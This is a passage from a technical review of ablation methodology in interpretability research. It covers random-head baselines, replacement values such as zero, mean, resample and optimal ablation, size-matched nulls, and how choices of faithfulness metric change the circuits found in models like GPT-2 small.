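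The held-out effect also needs a baseline, since removing almost any head may do some harm. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 that excluded the chosen heads but matched them layer by layer, with three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. Matching by layer matters because later layers build on the output of early ones, so damage to an early head can spread further. Huang also repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 6 layers and 72 heads. The table gives the average effect per head on held-out prompts, in nats.

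| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads from any layer | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Chosen heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying effect minus arithmetic effect | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, removing the chosen heads affected copying more than removing any of the random sets did (p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give). The effect is therefore real, and much larger than that of removing arbitrary heads.

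A single random set would have been much weaker evidence. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. In one test they forced 100 heads to attend to either the right or the wrong part of an image and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. Random sets of 100 heads from matching layers gave differences from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 sets they had chosen for their attention patterns did significantly better than its random sets. An earlier study that steered heads in this way had used only one random set for comparison. In a test closer to ablation, Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. The random sets had almost no effect, but two of the chosen sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about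 0.12, more than any of 250 random sets.

The number of random draws matters less when the chosen heads do far more damage than the random ones. According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five chosen heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Sometimes the random heads do so much damage that the finding no longer holds. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that random heads from matching layers in GPT-Neo reached 97.1% on its measure of damage, so it treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

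To test whether the damage in GPT-2 small was specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. Removing the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, so the subtraction left only a third of their effect on copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large, giving p = 0.078. Huang then ran the test once more with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274, although the chosen heads still had a larger effect on copying than the random sets. In DistilGPT2 the difference was clear, with p = 0.001.

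The positions of the chosen heads are another reason for caution about GPT-2 small. Induction heads are the usual explanation of how a transformer continues a repeated sequence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks GPT-2's heads by how strongly they show the induction attention pattern. The top five (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) are all in layers 5 to 7. Huang's five heads include none of these, and four of them are in the first two layers. Removing those early heads may simply damage information that many later heads depend on. Huang does not claim that the five heads do the copying.

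*Spectral Probe-Circuits* has a clearer case of specific damage. It ablated four heads in the first layer of a transformer and, as a control, four others from the same layer. Both ablations made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss (a measure of prediction error) from 1.706 to 1.823 for the chosen heads and to 1.802 for the controls. On the task under study, ablating the chosen heads cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while accuracy was 0.847 after ablating the controls. General damage was similar for both sets, so it cannot explain the difference on the task.

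Huang's arithmetic control is weaker because GPT-2 small cannot do the sums. Ablation can still lower log-probability there, but the model has no arithmetic ability to damage. Huang tried no other control task and split the prompts into halves only one way. The study also used only zero ablation, which risks off-distribution damage. The faulty code failed equally badly on DistilGPT2, where its correlation with the corrected method was 0.001 and the top five heads again had none in common. Both models belong to the same family, so the effects and controls may differ in other architectures.

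## Damage done by the replacement value

Even when the code removes the right component and the metric registers the damage, the replacement value may have done the harm.

Suppose one neuron in an image classifier outputs about 5 on every picture, so its output doesn't help tell cats from dogs. A later neuron computes max(0, n + s − 5), where n is the first neuron's output and s is a signal from elsewhere in the network, equal to 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. While n is 5, the later neuron outputs 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. If a researcher sets n to zero, the later neuron outputs 0 for both, and the classifier can't tell them apart. If the researcher sets n to its average, almost nothing changes. The zero ablation shows that the classifier depends on the 5, since training fitted the later neuron's threshold to it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first neuron recognises cats or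 dogs.

Language models contain real cases of this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation has a size of about 0.2. Sun and colleagues overwrote these large activations (at most four per text in LLaMA2-7B) in the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

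| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. That control makes the zero ablation look more convincing by confirming that these few activations are special. Only the mean replacement shows that they carry almost no information about the text and act as fixed offsets. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing massive activations ruins some models but barely affects others, such as Falcon-2-11B, and found no clear predictor of which models are affected.

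### What each replacement removes and leaves

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that the rest of the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

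An ablation can delete a component's information or spoof it by inserting false information, and spoofing can raise the loss much more. If a classifier relies on a single component to tell a cat from a dog, the sensible output after deletion is 50% for each, a loss of 0.69 nats. If the ablation instead inserts the value for a dog when the picture shows a cat, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. The common replacements combine deletion and spoofing in different proportions.

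| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | When it takes the network off-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including any constant part | Nothing | When the usual value is far from zero |
| Noise | Some of the information, depending on the size of the noise | The original value, blurred | When the noise is large |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the averaging dataset | Whatever is constant across it | When the average is a value that the component never takes |
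| Resample | The link to the current input | The constant part, plus information about another input | When the new value conflicts with the rest of the network |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recover from ablations, notes that zero is usually off-distribution unless the network was trained with whole layers switched off at random. Such training teaches a network to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson point out that this training also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

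*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) ablated growing numbers of units in image classifiers and found that zeroing them did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because units in such networks often output exactly zero, so the mean can be a less typical value. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed weights instead of activations and got nearly the same result whether it replaced them with zero or with the overall average of the weights, because that average was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

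*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation lets a researcher study one language task without breaking general grammar, because it keeps whatever is constant across the dataset. It works badly for a component that outputs +3 on half of its inputs and −3 on the other half, since the average is 0, which later layers never receive. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead. An average can also leak information. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position but pooled the later positions, because the IOI sentences differ in length. Without pooling, the average at the last position of the longest sentence would be that sentence's own activation.

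Resample ablation always inserts a value that the component produces on another input. *The Hydra Effect* describes it as probably the most principled option, and adds that it averages the effects of many replacements, while mean ablation measures the effect of one average activation. Its drawback is spoofing, in which the inserted value gives the rest of the network evidence for the input it came from.

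Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on a single scale. They took a component whose activation is a on one statement and a′ on a version with the opposite truth value, and wrote m for the midpoint of the two. The dose of a replacement v is then:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 substitutes the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4 and each value is 2 away from it. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4) / 2 = −2. This pushes the activation further towards "false" than the false statement does, instead of removing the distinction between true and false. If the dataset average is 3, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.5, which is also past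 the neutral point. Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on true-or-false judgements and found that the contributions of most later components they tested changed roughly linearly between doses of +1 and −1. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so ablations in that range give a poor estimate of what happens at ordinary values.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement that does the least harm. Write M(x) for the intact model's output on input x, and L for the loss, a measure of how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. The optimal replacement for a component A is the constant:

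a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x | do(A := a)), M(x) ) ]

Here E is the average over the task's inputs, and "argmin" picks the value of a that minimizes this average. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it step by step with gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

Replacing a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss can't do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. Resample ablation uses a different value each time, but its average loss is an average of the losses from many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All of these methods remove the same information about the input, because they make the component's value independent of it. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra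 damage from the older methods to spoofing.

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small in turn on the IOI task, and found that the replacement value caused most of the damage. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

The methods also disagreed about which components mattered. For a reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero ablation.

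Li and Janson found a similar contrast when locating factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. An earlier method, causal tracing, adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores one group of components at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. With noise, the important layers did not stand out clearly. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability, while layers that seemed to play little part recovered 7.0% on average. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead, the peak rose to 42.6% (layers 30 to 34) and the average for the layers that seemed unimportant fell to 1.7%.

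Optimal ablation assumes that a component's importance is the performance the network loses when it makes the best of that component's absence. This is a reasonable definition, but not the only one, and it has several consequences:

- The constant depends on the task data. If every prompt in the dataset had the same answer, the constant could help supply that answer and make the component look unimportant.
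- Some spoofing can remain. If every value that a component can take is strong evidence for some particular input, no neutral constant exists.
- The search may find a value that sets off a mechanism the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

Optimal ablation also takes too long on large models, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A faster version, which fitted the constants separately from the search for a circuit, did about as well as mean ablation and worse than replacing activations with those from a matched altered prompt. Their scoring also used altered prompts, which favoured that last method. They prefer such prompts partly because each component then receives only values that it really produces.

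### The size-matched null

Another approach keeps an ordinary replacement value and measures how much harm any change of that size would have done. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for an image classifier that combines attention and Mamba layers. They ablated its "mixers", the attention or Mamba layers that pass information between parts of a picture. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six mixers of each kind.

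Mean ablation perturbs the residual stream by the mixer's average output minus its actual output. If a mixer outputs (4, 1, 2) and its average is (1, 1, 3), the perturbation is (−3, 0, 1). A size-matched null adds the same numbers with the channels shuffled, for example (0, 1, −3), or with some signs flipped, for example (3, 0, 1). Both have the same length as the original perturbation and enter the network at the same place, but they no longer match what the mixer computed. Kousar and Zia kept each shuffle fixed across images and averaged over ten shuffles.

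They ran every test on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each block, they calculated a content effect:

C = 100 × average over images of (correct under the null − correct under the real ablation)

Each term is 1 if the classifier gets the image right and 0 if it doesn't, so C is in percentage points. A positive C means the real ablation lowers accuracy more than a meaningless change of the same size.

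In MambaVision-T, ablation and its null did almost the same damage. The content effect pooled over all 12 blocks was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016), well inside the ±0.10 points that Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to count as no difference. Ablating L2B4, an attention mixer, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, the largest effect of any block, but its null lowered accuracy by 1.29. An ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important block. Kousar and Zia argue that it ranks first because it received the largest perturbation, at a place where the network is sensitive to any change. Perturbations of about the same relative size reduced accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention mixer and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer. Mamba mixers always come before attention mixers within a stage of this model, so the experiment can't show whether mixer type or position explains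 the difference.

To check that their test could detect a real difference, Kousar and Zia also ran it on two classifiers that use only attention. The real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The null can also be misleading. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling may put large values into channels that are normally small, which is off-distribution. The sign-flip null keeps the size of every channel, and in MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same pooled effect, −0.005 points. However, it leaves about half of the channels exactly as in the real ablation, so it is a weaker control.

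As a third check, Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its output on another image. This ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation had (correlation 0.96) and did somewhat more damage. The extra damage is unsurprising because the difference between two independent activations has twice the variance of one activation's distance from the mean, which makes the perturbation about √2 times as large.

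#### Scaling by damage

Kousar and Zia warn against concluding that MambaVision's blocks compute nothing specific. Losing a single block costs this model very little, and a block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. They therefore also calculated the content effect as a share of the damage:

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

Here d is the accuracy lost by ablating a block, v is the sampling variance of C, and the sums run over the blocks. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce all the damage and about 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

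| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Largest content effect in either direction (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

By this measure, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T, and DeiT-Small differs from both. The value for MambaVision-B is within the noise. Pooling can also hide effects. Swin-T's pooled effect was only +0.07 points, although eight of its 12 blocks had significant effects, six in one direction and two in the other.

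The number of shuffles also affected the results. The content effect in the first block of Swin-T was +1.65 points with one shuffle but +0.32 with ten. The source of the average mattered too. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels but kept the old averages, the pooled effect was −0.005 points. When they recalculated the averages at the new size, it was +0.23. The mismatched averages had added the same irrelevant change to the ablations and the nulls, which hid the difference between them.

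#### Removing groups of blocks

Kousar and Zia saw an effect from the content of MambaVision-T's blocks when they removed all six mixers of one type together. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost. In the last column, the blocks in each stage share one shuffle, so perturbations that pointed in the same direction before shuffling still do afterward and can add up.

| Mixers removed | Sum of the six single ablations | All six together | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffles |
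|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

Removing the attention mixers together did about seven times as much damage as the sum of their single effects, and the size and alignment of the perturbations explain less than half of that damage. This joint effect could not be seen in the single-block results. The result for pairs of neighbouring blocks was weaker. Of the four pairs with the strongest joint effects, only one did significantly more damage than its shared-shuffle null.

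The null matches the size and place of a perturbation but not its direction. If the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others, the comparison attributes the effect of that sensitivity to the block's content, whatever the block computed. The results also come from one family of hybrid models, with a single trained copy of each size. The same kind of control is possible in language models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares removing chosen features with removing random ones, where enough random features are removed to change the residual stream by a vector of about the same length.

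### When an off-distribution state is harmless

Replacing part of an activation vector can create an unfamiliar state even if each number in it is ordinary on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They also tested three common types of intervention in real networks, and each produced states further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other.

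Such a state can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, a layer outputs four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and the next layer has three neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

neuron 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

neuron 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. A researcher subtracts the average state for class B from the average state for class A to get (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), then adds this difference to each class B state to see whether the answer changes.

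| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

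Both answers change to class A, as the researcher hoped. But the first changes only because of neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input and plays no part in how the network recognises class A.

Other unfamiliar states do no harm because the output stays the same. This happens when the next layer's weights cancel a change exactly, or when later layers use only the sign of a number and an intervention moves it from 3 to 30. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer can still mislead someone studying the steps inside the layer, though not someone studying only its output.

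Li and Janson question whether it is useful to object that a replacement value is off-distribution. The other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so changing a single neuron nearly always creates a combination that would not occur naturally. They object instead to spoofing, which can happen even when the replacement is an ordinary value from another input.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural states reveals which interventions mislead. They planted extra pathways in four language models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers don't change, but an intervention can activate them. Switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, distance was a poor guide. On a task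 that required choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones.

Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later neurons within the range they show on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or more when a planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

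Liu and Chen then applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This supports the view that most off-distribution states are harmless, though the test can miss unusual combinations. The result was different in Qwen2.5-7B, where they trained an intervention to change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs while barring it from the directions that normally carry that choice. About 30% of its successes depended on out-of-range activity in later layers.

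## Circuit tests that change with the protocol

Testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it usually overwrites most of the network at once, so the replacement value matters even more than when ablating a single component. The researcher also has several other choices to make.

### The share of the behaviour recovered

Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit by the share of the logit difference it recovered. Write LD(M) for the full model's mean logit difference and LD(C) for the mean after ablating everything outside the circuit:

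faithfulness = LD(C) / LD(M) × 100%

For the IOI circuit, the score is 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%. A negative score would mean that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on average, and a score above 100% would mean that its average logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the whole model's.

Other researchers first subtract a baseline. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, use the full model's score on an altered prompt:

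F = (LD(C) − LD(altered)) / (LD(M) − LD(altered))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of the fully ablated model instead. The baseline can change the result even if the circuit's output stays the same. Suppose the altered prompt swaps the two names, which flips the model's preference and makes LD(altered) −3.56. The circuit's LD of 3.10 then gives (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 94%. If the altered prompt leaves the model neutral between the names, the baseline is 0 and the result is 87% again.

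A high score shows that the circuit can support the behaviour, but the intact model may not depend on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the damage from ablating the circuit as a share of the damage from ablating every candidate component. The two measures can conflict. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a set of attention heads that kept accuracy high with all other heads set to zero, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the circuit under study. The high score may have come from redundancy, or from zeroing heads that had been interfering with the right answer.

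### Six choices and seven studies

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, showed in 2024 how far the score depends on the method. They list six choices:

- **Granularity:** the parts can be layers, heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features.
- **Component type:** the test can ablate a node (a component's whole output), an edge (what one component passes to one later component) or a path from input to output.
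- **Value:** the replacement can be zero, a mean, noise or an activation from another prompt.
- **Token positions:** the test can treat a component the same way at every token, or keep it only at the tokens where the circuit uses it.
- **Direction:** the researcher can damage a run on the ordinary prompt, or run an altered prompt and restore activations from the ordinary one.
- **Set:** the intervention can apply to the circuit or to everything outside it.

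They then compared seven earlier studies, labelled here by the task or method. No two had made the same six choices.

| Study | Parts | Component type | Replacement from | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Ordinary prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Ordinary prompt | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node (path in the search) | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
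| Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Altered prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Node | Ordinary prompt | All (specific in the search) | Restore the circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Altered prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Altered prompt | Specific | Ablate the rest |

The last column combines direction and set, and its two tests are not equivalent. When a researcher restores the circuit during a run on an altered prompt, the restored information can also reach the output through connections outside the circuit. If the researcher instead ablates every other connection during a run on the ordinary prompt, the information can reach the output only through the circuit.

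### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves intact every connection between two heads in the circuit, including connections that are not part of the circuit.

Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections too, and the score rose substantially. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, which also respected token positions, the median was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ignored token positions or replaced mean ablation with resample ablation. The difference between the two ablation methods was significant for nodes but not for edges. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues argue that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the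 circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

Ablating connections instead of whole components can also lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected. The two studies found differences in opposite directions, so a reader cannot estimate a connection-level score by applying a fixed correction to the component-level one.

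The score also depends on the order of the names. The answer is the first name in an ABBA sentence, such as the one about Mary and John, and the second in a BABA sentence. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was consistently more faithful on BABA sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for four circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2, each using a different sentence type. All four scored higher on BABA sentences, including the circuit found on ABBA sentences, which scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA. All the scores were low, which limits what the comparison can show about good circuits.

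A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 5 / 7 = 71%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first, and some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, because scores that are far too high and far too low can average out to nearly 100%.

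Miller and colleagues found similar problems with the docstring and sports circuits. The sports task is to name the sport of a famous football, basketball or baseball player. With the whole model mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the altered prompt always named a player of a different sport. They add that a low score does not refute the sports study, which was meant to find where the model recalls a player's sport, not the whole circuit.

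### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues tested whether one of these protocols must be right and the others mistaken. They used two tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a written program, so the algorithm was known exactly. One of the transformers outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, so it carries the same information for every input of a given length.

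The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces that information with identical information from another input. An earlier evaluation tested three search methods that relied on resample ablation, using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

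Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. For IOI, zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps that part and tests only how the model chooses between names. Both tests are reasonable, but a circuit that passes one should not be marked wrong for failing the other. Some choices do have a correct answer. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections if the circuit is defined by connections, and ablating at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them.

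### A head that disappears under one metric

The search for a circuit is sensitive to similar choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 small on IOI sentences after altering the second mention of the repeated name, either by replacing it with the other name or by adding random noise to the vector that represents it. They then restored one head's activation at a time from the original sentence and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

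With swapped names, they detected both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, when they measured logit difference, but missed head 11.10 when they measured probability. The original answer has a probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by 0.03 at most. The cut-off for detection was −0.027, and head 11.10 reached −0.022. A harmful head would have had to push the probability almost to zero to be detected, a limit that doesn't apply to the logit difference because it has no lower bound.

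Noise caused a different error. Head 0.10, a duplicate token head, helps with the task, but it appeared to hinder the task when the test used noise and measured probability. Its attention pattern had largely disappeared, perhaps because a head in the first layer receives the noisy vectors directly. Noise also disrupted the name movers, which are later heads. They put 58% of their attention on the right name in ordinary sentences, but under noise they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. When the names were swapped instead, the name movers kept their attention pattern, with the names exchanged.

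The results also depended on which part of the sentence Zhang and Nanda altered. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but all three in almost every version of the experiment when they changed the first two names. Every head they detected in the main experiment belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but the protocol affected which of the circuit's heads they detected and whether head 0.10 appeared to help or hinder.

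### Choosing what to ablate

Many automated methods search for the smallest set of components that still does the task when everything else is ablated. This search can create a circuit that the model does not use.

Suppose six components add +4, −4, +3, −3, +1 and −1 to the logit difference between two words. The total is 0, so the model has no preference. If a search may ablate any of them, it can keep only +4 and +3 and get a logit difference of 7. The result is a two-component "circuit" for a preference the model doesn't have. Larger networks offer far more combinations, with about 10^57 ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000.

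This concern arose in work on making networks easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, leaving each neuron few connections, and then pruned them to the parts needed for one task. Drori (2026), in the forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. As Gao and colleagues had reported, the circuits were easy to interpret and usually smaller than those from ordinary models.

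Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods,", the model had to predict "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". The difference is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

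A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one boy and one girl, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The original model was right on 81% of sentences with two boys or two girls, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in random starting point and data order, 77 reached a low enough loss to count. Many of those 77 circuits got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong, so pruning had found a rule that the model was not using.

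Part of the cause may be layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's residual stream before the model computes logits. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling at the intact model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The new circuits handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling did not reliably solve the problem.

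One commenter on the post, who gave the cancellation explanation used in the example above, proposed that after the search has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary should choose which of the others to ablate to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the adversary would ablate only +1. The two kept components and the remaining −4, −3 and −1 would then add up to −1, and the apparent preference would disappear. The commenter warned that an unrestricted adversary could also break a genuine circuit by exploiting random noise. Another commenter objected that finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of randomly shaped metal does not prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose.

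The replacement value also affected the size of these circuits. Drori switched from mean to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later concluded that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it required about 100 more nodes for choosing a pronoun. A commenter reported the opposite effect on circuit size in their own experiments. Drori's results concern the pruning method and do not show that training with sparse weights is a mistake.

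### Results that survived a change of method

Some findings hardly depend on what replaces the ablated activations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high, so that 3 + 3 makes 7. When the study ablated a particular group of heads, the model gave the ordinary answer every time, whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or replacement with activations from a matched ordinary sum.

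Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide broader evidence from five language models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They took the 10% of components that scored as most important on each prompt, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts. They then removed this circuit and compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs:

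necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model gets 90% right, 81% without the random set and 27% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6. They also calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus the average it loses without the circuits of the other five tasks. They found the circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients. The table shows averages for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs.

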